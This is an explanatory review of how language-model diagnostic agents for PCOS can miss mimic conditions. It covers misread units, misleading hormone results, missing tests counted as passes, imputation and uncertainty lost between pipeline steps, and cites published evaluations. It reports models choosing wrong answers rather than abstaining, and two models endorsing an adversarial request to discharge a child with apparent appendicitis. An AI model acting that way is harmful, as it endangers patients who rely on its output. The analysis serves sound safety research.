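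*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) reports a related pattern outside medicine. When the test expressed a quantity in a different unit, a Mistral model gave the wrong value 301 times, and 265 of those answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. A tenfold error could turn 5 ng/mL into 0.5 ng/mL, which may be well within the acceptable range. These results may not apply to the largest current models, but some hospitals may prefer smaller models that can run on their own computers and keep patient records in-house.

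### Correct numbers that mislead

Sometimes the system copies a laboratory value correctly, but the value is misleading. The table shows the direction of the error that each of five such problems usually causes.

| Problem | What the report shows | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Macroprolactin | Raised prolactin, most of it inactive | False alarm |
| Hook effect in a prolactin test | Normal or mildly raised prolactin despite a large tumour | Missed mimic |
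| Central hypothyroidism | Normal TSH despite too little thyroid hormone | Missed mimic |
| Biotin in a TSH or prolactin test | A falsely low value | Missed mimic, or a false alarm for an overactive thyroid |
| Biotin in a testosterone test | A falsely high value | False evidence of androgen excess |

Five women in the metoclopramide study had macroprolactin, a mostly inactive form in which prolactin is bound to an antibody. This complex stays in the blood for a long time, and many tests count it as prolactin. A laboratory can check for it by removing the large complexes and measuring prolactin again. An exclusion agent that skips this check may name hyperprolactinaemia as the alternative cause and wrongly rule out PCOS in a woman who has it.

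The high-dose hook effect is more dangerous because it can make a patient with a very large prolactinoma appear to have a normal or slightly raised prolactin level. Prolactin tests usually use a "sandwich" design, in which one antibody holds the hormone in place and a second attaches to it and produces a signal. When hormone levels are extremely high, separate molecules fill both sets of antibodies, so few complete sandwiches form and the signal drops. Diluting the sample and retesting it reveals the true value.

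Parlak, Ellidağ and Türkkahraman (2015), in *High-Dose Hook Effect in 17-Hydroxyprogesterone Assay*, describe a 14-year-old girl who had unwanted hair, no periods and high androgens, but whose 17-hydroxyprogesterone was below 0.05 ng/mL. Her doctors did not expect so low a value, so they repeated the test on a diluted sample and got 115.4 ng/mL. She probably had a more severe form of the disease than the one that mimics PCOS, and the milder form would rarely produce such a high level. But the case still shows why a result should be checked against the patient's other findings, since a system that compares each number only with its own threshold would have accepted the first result.

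In central hypothyroidism, the pituitary gland fails to stimulate the thyroid properly. The pituitary cannot raise TSH as it does in ordinary thyroid failure, so TSH may be normal or low, and the doctor must measure free T4, a thyroid hormone, to find the problem. The condition is rare, but a large pituitary tumour can cause it as well as high prolactin.

Biotin (vitamin B7) is a popular supplement for hair, skin and nails. Many hormone tests use the strong bond between biotin and a protein called streptavidin to hold their parts together, and high levels of biotin in the blood interfere with that bond. *Interpretation of common endocrine laboratory tests* explains that this makes sandwich tests read too low. In competitive tests, the patient's hormone competes with a labelled version for the same antibodies, so a weaker signal means more hormone. Biotin also weakens this signal, which makes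 the result too high.

*The clinical significance of low dose biotin supplements* describes how biotin interference makes TSH read falsely low and free T4 falsely high. In a healthy woman, this combination looks like an overactive thyroid. In a woman with an underactive thyroid, the interference could lower a high TSH reading into the normal range, so the test would miss her condition.

*Clinically Significant Lab Errors due to Vitamin B7 (Biotin) Supplementation* also lists testosterone among the affected tests. Antibody tests for testosterone are usually competitive, because the molecule is too small for two antibodies to bind at once. A laboratory whose tests are susceptible to biotin could therefore report falsely high testosterone and falsely low prolactin in the same woman. Both errors would make her look more like a typical PCOS patient, and someone with thinning hair has an obvious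 reason to take biotin.

Whether biotin distorts a thyroid test depends on the dose and on how the manufacturer designed the test. According to *Approach to the Patient With Raised Thyroid Hormones and Nonsuppressed TSH*, 50 µg a day meets normal nutritional needs, while some medical uses involve 5 to 30 mg, at least a hundred times as much. The review cites advice to stop biotin for 24 hours before TSH and free thyroid hormone tests. A language model could usefully check a patient's notes for biotin if someone had asked about supplements and recorded the answer.

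### From Llama 2 to current models

Early language models struggled to tell whether a laboratory result was low, normal or high, even when given its reference range. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested three models on this task in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. Llama 2 Chat correctly classified 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones. The best of the three, OASST, reached 70.2% and 77.2%.

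Hager and colleagues also tested models' diagnoses on records from patients with four abdominal diseases, including appendicitis. Removing normal laboratory results generally made the models more accurate, but it would be a poor fix for an exclusion step, which relies on normal results to rule out mimics. Once a filter removes a normal prolactin value, the record looks as if nobody ordered the test.

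These findings are now mostly of historical interest, as is an early result for GPT-4. *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered only 46.7% of 30 questions from physicians about laboratory results.

Hager and several co-authors have since helped to repeat the abdominal test with newer models. In the original study, the three general-purpose models diagnosed 58.8% to 67.8% of patients correctly when given all the information at once. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this version of the test in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* and found accuracies of 82.0% to 90.4%. The lowest of the new scores came from a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 70 billion for the Llama 2 models. Most of the newer models were small or inexpensive,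 so the strongest current ones may do better.

This is a large improvement in diagnosis, but it does not show how often the newer models misread a laboratory value, because they also received the radiology findings. In the original data, 791 of 957 radiology reports for appendicitis directly described a dilated, enlarged or fluid-filled appendix. A model could misread such a patient's blood tests and still get the diagnosis right. For a woman with PCOS-like symptoms and NCCAH, there is no equivalent scan from which a model could correct the mistake.

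*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (2026) tests laboratory interpretation more directly, using real Chinese-language blood count reports from a single centre. The three models differed markedly in performance and in their patterns of error. The paper recommends limiting language models to low-risk, structured tasks and having experts review high-risk diagnostic reasoning. Ruling out a mimic is high-risk because a mistake can leave a disease untreated.

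*Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 100 laboratory medicine cases and found that they gave unsafe recommendations only rarely. All the cases came from one textbook. Textbook cases are usually coherent and include the relevant results, whereas results in real records can be missing or contradictory.

Even a model that compares numbers perfectly can misread a result if it uses the wrong reference range. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review, warns that language models can give inaccurate reference information, and that laboratory reports often depend on the method or instrument. Giving the model the laboratory's own range is therefore safer than relying on the model's memory.

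But the laboratory's range may not be the right threshold for excluding a disease. After ovulation, 17-hydroxyprogesterone exceeds 2 ng/mL in half of healthy women, so a range that covers most of them must extend above 2 ng/mL. A result of 2.5 ng/mL could fall within that range and still be too high to rule out NCCAH. If the laboratory doesn't flag it, a model that looks only for flagged results will treat NCCAH as ruled out.

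### Similar patients with different diagnoses

An exclusion step must also let one abnormal result change a diagnosis that otherwise fits the patient. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill with pairs of intensive care patients. The two patients in each pair had similar values for the measurements most informative about a disease, but the hospital's diagnosis codes listed that disease for only one of them. The model received measurements from each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and answered yes or no to whether the patient had the disease. In the paper's illustration, one patient has bacterial pneumonia and the other has a flare of lupus, an autoimmune disease. GPT-4 identifies the pneumonia but misses the lupus, despite blood results that point to it.

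GPT-4o scored 0.68 when Yu and colleagues counted patients individually, but only 0.37 when they counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.58 to 0.20. Some of the drop is expected, because it is harder to get two answers right than one. Flipping a coin would score 0.50 on individual patients and 0.25 on pairs.

If the two scores cover the same pairs, they also show that GPT-4o gave both patients the same answer in most pairs, despite the differences between them. A score of 0.68 means an average of 0.64 errors per pair. Since 63% of pairs contained at least one error, only about 1% can have contained two. In the other 62%, GPT-4o was right about exactly one patient. The correct answer is yes for one patient and no for the other, so it must have given both the same answer.

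The models were also more likely to miss a disease than to wrongly report one. Across the tests, GPT-4o correctly identified 50% of the patients who had the disease in question and 85% of those who did not, and the other models showed a gap in the same direction. If an exclusion agent with this bias checks whether a patient has NCCAH, it is more likely to answer "no" and let the diagnosis pass.

The prompt may have contributed to this. It required a yes or no even when the model was uncertain and banned phrases such as "unable to judge". The models also gave a confidence score, and Yu and colleagues found that a threshold slightly below the default of 0.5 worked better. This change raised the share of sick patients that GPT-4o recognised from 52% to 65%. Its confidence scores therefore contained useful information that its yes-or-no answers left out, although a lower threshold also brings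 more false alarms.

Yu and colleagues sorted all 128,904 wrong answers into four types:

- **Combinatorial neglect (34.0%):** the model notices individual clues but fails to combine them. An exclusion agent might treat a borderline 17-hydroxyprogesterone level and the use of prednisone as two minor facts, when together they call for another test.
- **Feature misweighting (23.1%):** the model gives a finding too much or too little importance.
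- **Comorbidity conflation (22.7%):** the model confuses the disease in question with the patient's other conditions.
- **Biomarker omission (20.3%):** the model mentions a key result in its explanation but ignores it in the decision, like an agent that reports a high prolactin level and passes the patient anyway.

Stronger models made fewer errors of omission, but combinatorial neglect accounted for nearly half of the errors by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The classification relies on the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

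The overall scores probably understate what language models can do in an exclusion step. The 200 diseases include sleep disorders and degeneration of the neck vertebrae, which are hard to diagnose from a day of intensive care measurements. Three physicians judged the measurements sufficient for reliable diagnosis, but that seems unlikely for neck degeneration. The 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the current ones. On the basic test of individual patients, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27, less than half the 0.56 of Qwen2.5-32B, an older and much less capable model. This suggests that the scores depended on the prompt or the answer format as well as on clinical ability.

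## What goes wrong when the test was never done?

If the 27-year-old's record has no 17-hydroxyprogesterone result, the exclusion step still has to return an output. A result can be missing for four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | Example | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered the test | The doctor thought PCOS was obvious | Order it |
| The result is pending | The sample has to wait for her next period | Hold the diagnosis until the result arrives |
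| Another clinic did the test | A fertility clinic has the result in its own system | Request the result |
| The result is unusable | She was taking prednisone when the nurse drew her blood | Repeat the test under better conditions |

In structured data, all four can leave the same empty field. A note such as "bloods done at fertility clinic" would show which one applies, and a language model could find it, but the information is lost if the data format has no place for it.

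Pending results are normal in PCOS testing. In *AutoPCOS*, Hou, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates PCOS risk from whatever data are available. They note that some hormone tests take longer than one menstrual cycle, and argue that waiting for every result is impractical. A provisional estimate is reasonable if someone updates it later. But if a pipeline runs once on an incomplete record and stores "PCOS confirmed", nothing prompts a second run when the last result arrives.

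Arshad, Armeni and colleagues (2026), in *Models of care on the management of women with polycystic ovary syndrome*, reviewed the records of 1,321 women at their first PCOS consultation in eight centres. They reported a completion rate for recommended blood tests of 88.2% in Turkey and Georgia and 82.4% in Greece. Those percentages equal 15 and 14 tests out of 17, so they may count the types of test a clinic used, not the women who had each one. Missing entries are also hard to interpret. Clinicians in these three countries assessed women's emotional wellbeing when they saw fit without recording it, so someone reading only the records would conclude that they had never done it.

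### How a blank becomes a pass

A programmer might write a simple exclusion step like this:

```
abnormal = [test for test in results if test.value > test.limit]

if abnormal:
    verdict = "Alternative: " + abnormal[0].cause
else:
    verdict = "Pass"
```

A check that looks only for abnormal results passes a woman with no results just as it passes one with three normal results, because an empty list contains nothing abnormal. Listing the test with an empty value may not help. Many programs store a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is greater than a limit returns false, just as it would for a normal value. A language model can make the same mistake by going from "no abnormal result found" to "other causes ruled out".

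Missing tests can greatly reduce the sensitivity of the exclusion step. Take the earlier group of 1,000 women, 40 of whom have NCCAH, and suppose that 250 of the 1,000 never had the test. If the missing tests are unrelated to the disease, ten of those 250 have NCCAH, and the exclusion step misses all ten. Of the 30 affected women who had the test, it catches 27 and misses three. The total number missed rises from four to 13, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 67.5%.

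901 women pass, with an average remaining risk of 1.4%. The 651 who had a normal result have a risk of about 0.5%, but the 250 without a result still have the original 4% risk. They all get the same verdict, so a doctor reading the report cannot tell which risk applies.

Something like this probably happened when He and colleagues evaluated Mapis. They used their own hospital's patients and a public dataset of 541 women from Kerala, India. Hou and colleagues, who used the same dataset, list its 12 laboratory measurements, which include TSH and prolactin but not 17-hydroxyprogesterone. Mapis therefore confirmed any PCOS diagnoses in this dataset without the standard test for NCCAH. He and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset lacks other important hormones, which limits its use for checking the exclusion logic.

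### Filled-in values

Many machine learning methods need a number in every field, so researchers fill the gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. AutoPCOS uses the median, the middle value among the patients who had the test. He et al. did the same for the conventional machine learning models they compared with Mapis, but they do not describe doing it for the agents.

Imputation is defensible for training a model on a group, because it keeps the rest of each patient's data in use, but it is a poor way to rule out a disease in one patient. Most women have normal prolactin, so the median is a normal value. If the median is 14 ng/mL, imputation assigns that value to a woman with an undiagnosed prolactinoma and no prolactin test, and later components will treat it as a measurement unless the system labels it as an estimate. AutoPCOS has a module that fills in every missing value in a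 user's dataset and lets the user download the completed file for research and clinical use, so an invented normal result could end up in a clinic's files.

Every untested woman gets the same median whether or not she has NCCAH, so the value has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her risk stays at 4%. A system that treats the median as a real normal result applies the ratio of one ninth from the earlier example and wrongly estimates her risk at about 0.5%.

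Filling gaps with the mean can cause the opposite error. *Clustering of non-invasive biomarkers to distinguish phenotype-related response differences* describes a PCOS dataset that includes TSH and prolactin, with missing values replaced by the mean. If nine women have a prolactin of 15 ng/mL and a tenth has 300, the median is 15 but the mean is 43.5, so every untested woman would falsely appear to have high prolactin. The researchers also removed any feature that was missing for more than 30% of patients. That rule would delete most tests that doctors order only on suspicion, such as cortisol for Cushing's syndrome.

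More sophisticated methods estimate a missing value from the patients who are most similar in other respects. This works badly for mimics. A woman with NCCAH resembles women with PCOS, whose 17-hydroxyprogesterone is usually normal, so her estimated value will probably be normal too. The review *Criteria for Diagnosis of Polycystic Ovary Syndrome during Adolescence* cites Demirci et al., who looked for another indicator that could separate the two conditions and concluded that measuring 17-hydroxyprogesterone was essential.

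AutoPCOS also discards the exclusion tests that its dataset does contain. Hou and colleagues removed every feature whose correlation with PCOS was weaker than 0.15. This removed TSH and prolactin, leaving anti-Müllerian hormone as the only laboratory test in the model. A correlation filter tends to remove even an excellent exclusion test. Suppose ten of the 541 women have a prolactinoma and not PCOS, and a prolactin test identifies all ten with no false positives. With 177 PCOS cases in the dataset, the correlation between a positive test and PCOS is only about −0.10, so the filter removes the test even though it decides the diagnosis for those ten women.

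Hou and colleagues present the output as a risk estimate that does not replace a clinical diagnosis. A doctor who uses it still has to rule out all the mimic conditions.

### What an absent test can reveal

Doctors don't order tests at random. Missingness is informative if knowing whether a patient had a test helps predict her outcome, even after accounting for the available results. An absent result can then be evidence for or against a disease.

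A missing test result can make a disease less likely or more likely, depending on why it is missing. Suppose 1% of the women at a clinic have Cushing's syndrome, and doctors order a cortisol test for 70% of the women who have it and 5% of those who don't (these numbers are invented). If nobody ordered the test for a woman, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, and her risk of having the syndrome falls to 0.3%. If a doctor ordered the test and the result is pending, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.05, or 14, and her risk rises to about 12%. The second risk is about 40 times the first, although there is no cortisol result in either case.

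An unordered test is reassuring only if the doctor could have seen a reason to order it. Women with NCCAH usually look like women with PCOS, so doctors are about equally likely to skip the 17-hydroxyprogesterone test in either group. The ratio of those two probabilities is then close to 1, and the missing test provides almost no information about which condition a woman has. The doctor may have just settled on PCOS early, or the test may have been too expensive.

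Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether language models use such patterns. They asked models to estimate the risk of dying for each of 500 emergency patients in a coronary care unit, using data from the first 48 hours. The gaps in the data were real, so if nobody had measured a patient's lactate, for example, the model received no lactate value. The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, and compared four prompts. The first left out absent tests, and the second listed them as "Not measured". The third also asked the model to consider why tests were absent and whether this was informative. The fourth told the model that doctors had skipped the tests because the patient was stable, and to treat their absence as a protective signal.

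The table gives the log-loss, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to what happened. Lower is better, and answering 50% for every patient would score 0.69.

| Model size (parameters) | Absent tests left out | "Not measured" | Asked to consider why | Told absence is protective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
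| 14 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Marking tests as "Not measured" made almost no difference to the models on average. The same kind of marker improved the score of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, from 0.58 to 0.52 (lower is better), so the markers did contain useful information. Asking the models to interpret the gaps helped the smallest one but made the two largest worse. Only the explicit instruction improved all four. Part of that gain may come from lower risk estimates overall. But the patients whose predictions improved tended to be those for whom the markers helped logistic regression, so the models were probably also using the pattern of missing tests.

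Adding solved examples to the prompt gave mixed results. With 20 examples, the 14-billion-parameter model's best score worsened from 0.43 to 0.59. Kobayashi and colleagues found that examples could make models far too certain that a severely ill patient would die when the patient survived.

These models are small by current standards, and predicting death in a coronary unit is a different task from ruling out a mimic. The instruction that worked best, which told the model that absent tests are protective, would be dangerous in a PCOS clinic. It would make a missing 17-hydroxyprogesterone result count as evidence against NCCAH, which is the error the exclusion step is meant to prevent. For Cushing's syndrome, the same instruction would be partly right. A useful instruction would have to be specific to the test and to how the clinic orders it.

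Kobayashi and colleagues add that a patient may give a chatbot only part of a blood test report. Because she chose which results to type in, a missing result is not evidence of what her doctor suspected.

### Diagnosing without laboratory results

The most direct experiment would take the records of women whose findings fit PCOS but who have a mimic, delete the one result that reveals the mimic, and check whether the system still confirms PCOS. The closest published study, *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025), removed every laboratory result at once. It compared GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 with DXplain, an expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in the 1980s. DXplain contains more than 2,680 disease profiles and ranks diseases by how well they explain a patient's findings.

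The researchers used 36 difficult cases that were unpublished as far as they knew, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The models read the case text, with or without the laboratory data. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so physicians marked the findings in each case and the researchers entered them. Each system ranked possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the correct one was in the top 25.

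| System | Correct diagnosis in top 25, without laboratory results | With laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

All three systems did better overall with laboratory results, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in its top five in 13 cases with laboratory results, up from 7 without them, and DXplain rose from 10 to 14. Gemini fell from 10 to 8, which could easily be chance with so few cases.

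The scoring matters more here than the fact that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are now old. A model succeeded if it listed the right disease in its top 25, even if it put a mimic first. The models were not asked to rule anything out or to note that the laboratory results were missing. For the 27-year-old, a list with PCOS first and NCCAH fourth would count as a success if she had either condition.

Mass General Brigham describes a study that gave 21 language models 29 published cases in stages, starting with symptoms and then adding examination findings and laboratory results. Testing ran from January to December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. 2 Minute Medicine reports that every model failed on more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings. Any answer that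 was not fully correct counted as a failure, but leaving even one disease off an otherwise good list can matter, because a doctor relying on the list has no prompt to order the test for it.

### Answering anyway

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether models hold back when they cannot give a sound answer. One set of experiments removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions. Another used health questions, many of which lacked important details or contained a trap, but neither set removed laboratory values.

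The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA, based on US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, from African medical schools. The researchers deleted the correct answer from half of the 990 questions, leaving only wrong options. The instructions did not identify the altered questions, but they allowed the models to abstain. The models still picked a wrong option in 55–81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53–82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

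An earlier Stanford study replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" instead of deleting it. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These error rates, 9–38%, are much lower than when the answer was deleted, perhaps because choosing a listed option is easier than declining to choose, though the models and questions also differed.

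An exclusion step that allows only "pass" or "alternative cause" resembles a question with the correct option removed. If a woman has had no prolactin test, both results are wrong. Handler and colleagues' results suggest that letting the model answer "not assessed" would help only some of the time, because their models had a similar option and mostly did not use it.

#### Vague questions without danger signs

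The open-ended part used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. For 181 of them, physicians had judged that the risk was low but the model needed more context. The five models answered 73–96% of these without asking for clarification. They failed on only 5–36% of another 180 questions, which also lacked context but were potentially urgent. The 181 low-risk questions account for about three-quarters of all failures by GPT-5.4, the best model overall on HealthBench.

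The scoring partly explains the gap. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without seeking clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. It could therefore pass an urgent question by recognising chest pain and sending the patient to hospital, without noticing that information was missing. The basic prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions, and the scoring was done by language models.

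Mimics of PCOS have more in common with the low-risk questions. Irregular periods and unwanted hair are familiar complaints with a common explanation, and neither suggests an emergency. A missing prolactin result does not look dangerous either. If a woman's voice had deepened over a few months, the model would have a warning sign of a tumour. The comparison has limits, because an exclusion agent is instructed to check three named tests, a cue that a general chatbot lacks.

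#### What a safety prompt changed

Handler and colleagues then added a safety instruction. On multiple-choice questions, the model had to abstain unless it was highly confident that an option was correct. On open-ended questions, it had to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and express uncertainty if it lacked information. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have held back, without and with the instruction. The last row covers 191 questions that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers.

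| Questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| Adversarial | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

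The instruction helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the multiple-choice questions but became less accurate on those that still had a correct answer. The other four models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on those questions. On HealthBench questions with enough context, the models asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of cases with either prompt, which suggests that the instruction did not make them overcautious.

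The HealthBench rates understate the problem, because 250 of the 861 questions had enough context that a direct answer did not count as a failure. The improvement there was also small, at 4 to 8 percentage points. One reason may be that the safety prompt told models to express uncertainty, while the scoring of low-risk questions depended on whether the model asked for clarification. Telling models to name the missing test and ask for it might work better.

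One adversarial question described a five-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge with both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A reporting agent that receives "PCOS confirmed" is in a similar position, because it has to write up a decision another component has already made.

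#### Making the agent keep looking

Software can also stop a model from finishing too soon. In *EviDx*, Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a diagnostic agent that has to request each section of a patient's record. When the agent tries to finish, a separate check lets it stop only if it has opened a large enough share of the available sections and its stated probabilities aren't spread too widely across possible diagnoses. Both requirements loosen as the search goes on.

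In one case of intestinal bleeding, a negative scan misled the agent, and it tried to finish after opening only 35% of the sections. The check blocked it, and after looking further, the agent correctly diagnosed Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the small intestine. Across 100 cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, the check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on open-ended diagnosis from 46% to 50%, a small gain for a sample of that size. The check intervened 492 times for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

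The check addresses evidence in the record that the agent has not read, but it does not establish whether anyone did a particular test. An agent could open every section of the 27-year-old's record, find no 17-hydroxyprogesterone result, and still get permission to finish.

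## How does a missed mimic become a confident diagnosis?

If the 27-year-old passes the exclusion step, her report will read "PCOS confirmed", whether her 17-hydroxyprogesterone was normal, misread or never measured. Her chance of having NCCAH can differ ninefold between these cases.

### The risk that remains after a pass

The remaining risk depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of candidates who have the mimic, s the sensitivity of the exclusion step, and t the share of women without the mimic who pass. Of all candidates, p(1 − s) have the mimic and pass anyway, while (1 − p)t pass correctly. Dividing the missed women by everyone who passes gives:

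remaining risk = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t]

With p = 4%, s = 90% and t = 95%, this is 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.912), or 0.44%.

If 30% of the candidates never had the test and pass anyway, the overall sensitivity falls to 0.70 × 90%, or 63%. Women without NCCAH pass slightly more often, because those who were never tested cannot get a false positive. If nobody had the test, everyone passes the step and the risk does not change.

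| Tests in the record | Sensitivity | Women who pass, per 1,000 | Missed mimics, per 1,000 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All present | 90% | 916 | 4 | 0.44% |
| 30% absent | 63% | 941 | about 15 | 1.6% |
| All absent | 0% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

As the rule-out step gets worse at detecting mimic conditions, it clears more women of them. A clinic that tracked only its workload would see fewer alarms and repeat tests, and might conclude that the system was working well.

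Misread values lower the sensitivity in the same way. Reading ng/mL as nmol/L would have cut sensitivity to 50% or less in the Israeli radioimmunoassay group. At 50%, the step misses 20 women per 1,000 and leaves a risk of about 2%. One consistent unit error can therefore do more harm than leaving 30% of the women untested.

With several mimics, the missed cases add up. Suppose that of 1,000 candidates, 4% have NCCAH, 3% have thyroid disease and 2% have hyperprolactinaemia, with no woman having more than one. Each mimic has its own check, which detects 90% of the women who have that mimic and passes 95% of those who don't, and errors in the checks are independent. About eight of the 90 women with a mimic pass all three checks, along with 780 of the 910 without one. The remaining risk that a woman who passes all three has a mimic is therefore 1.0%.

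If 17-hydroxyprogesterone is absent from every record, as in the Kerala dataset, the risk rises to 4.7%. About 41 women with a mimic now pass, and 36 of them have NCCAH. The two working checks help little because they test for other diseases.

Unlisted mimics have a similar effect. If all three tests are present but ten of the 910 women have Cushing's syndrome, about nine of them are likely to pass, which raises the remaining risk from 1.0% to 2.1%.

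### Several checks of the same record

Adding more checking agents seems like an easy way to reduce the risk. Suppose that 5% of raised 17-hydroxyprogesterone values are lost when a model structures the record, and that a checking agent wrongly clears 10% of those that reach it. With one checking agent, the system then misses 14.5% of the raised values.

All three agents read the same structured record, so they all miss the 5% of cases in which it is garbled. Each agent independently misses 10% of the remaining cases, so all three miss the same case 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10³, or 5.1%, of the time. That is about 17 times the 0.3% we would expect if each agent's overall miss rate of 14.5% were independent of the others'. Even a hundred agents would still miss 5% of cases, because they would all read the same garbled records.

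The same limit applies when the laboratory value is accurate but misleading, such as a low result from an afternoon sample. No amount of rereading will reveal the 8 a.m. level. Doing better than the 5% requires another source of information, such as the laboratory's original report or a second blood sample.

Even the agents' own mistakes are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

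For an exclusion step that can only pass or fail a patient, that figure would be 100%, because there is only one way to miss a mimic. Two agents that both miss it will always agree, so their agreement gives no sign of a problem.

### How doubt gets lost between steps

Suppose the 27-year-old had her blood taken in the afternoon while she was on prednisone for asthma. Her 17-hydroxyprogesterone was 1.9 ng/mL, just under the usual threshold of 2. Both the timing and the drug could have lowered it, and her doctor wrote this down. Here is how that note might pass through a pipeline:

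| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Doctor's note | "17-OHP 1.9 ng/mL, afternoon sample, on prednisone. Repeat after the course ends." |
| Structured record | 17-hydroxyprogesterone: 1.9 ng/mL |
| NCCAH check | Ruled out |
| Exclusion step | Pass |
| Final report | "PCOS confirmed. Other causes have been excluded." |

Every number is correct, and 1.9 is below 2. But the model dropped the doubt when it copied the value into a format with no place for the doctor's comment. By the end, nobody can distinguish this woman from one whose early-morning sample measured 0.5 ng/mL.

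*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a general problem. A component has to commit to one answer while it is still uncertain, and the next component receives the answer without the uncertainty. One of the paper's examples is a structured field that doesn't show whether the extracted value is correct. Leaving out the uncertainty also has a practical advantage, since detailed descriptions of it make the input to later steps longer and more expensive (*LProp*, 2026).

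Structured data can preserve some kinds of uncertainty. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a travel-booking agent receives a form with no departure airport, so it stops and asks for one. When the same request arrives as ordinary text, the agent guesses and books a flight from the wrong city. An exclusion step could likewise stop and ask for the result when the prolactin field is empty. But the comment about prednisone would need its own field, which the system's designers would have had to anticipate.

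Checking only the final report may catch errors too late. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains of agents that analyse company finances. In its opening example, an early agent gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. Later agents turn such errors into confident prose. Without any checks, 60.7% of the errors survived. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, because the text no longer contained the information needed to verify the original figures. *The Hallucination Snowball* argues that medical pipelines that extract facts and then summarise them have the same flaw, though its experiments covered only finance.

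Mapis is somewhat better protected because its reporting agent receives all the findings as well as the diagnosis. That agent could detect a high prolactin value that the exclusion agent had missed, but not the prednisone if the first model had left it out of the structured record.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents on electronic health records. In one case, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the pituitary gland does not stimulate the adrenal glands enough. The agent retrieved the relevant records but took a raised level of renin, an enzyme from the kidneys, as evidence of Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that she did not need and that could cause high blood pressure and low potassium. The wrong diagnosis then went into the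 final documentation.

Agents later in the diagnostic process can sometimes catch such errors. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) tested a multi-agent system on 30 complex cases, each with a clinical error planted at an early stage. The system scored 4.07 points higher than a single general-purpose model on an evaluation that covered eight aspects of quality, including error detection. The paper attributes part of the gain to an agent that checks the diagnosis it receives for mistakes. This is encouraging, but the developers were testing their own system on errors it was designed to find, and the overall score does not show how many of the 30 errors the system caught.

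### When the agents agree

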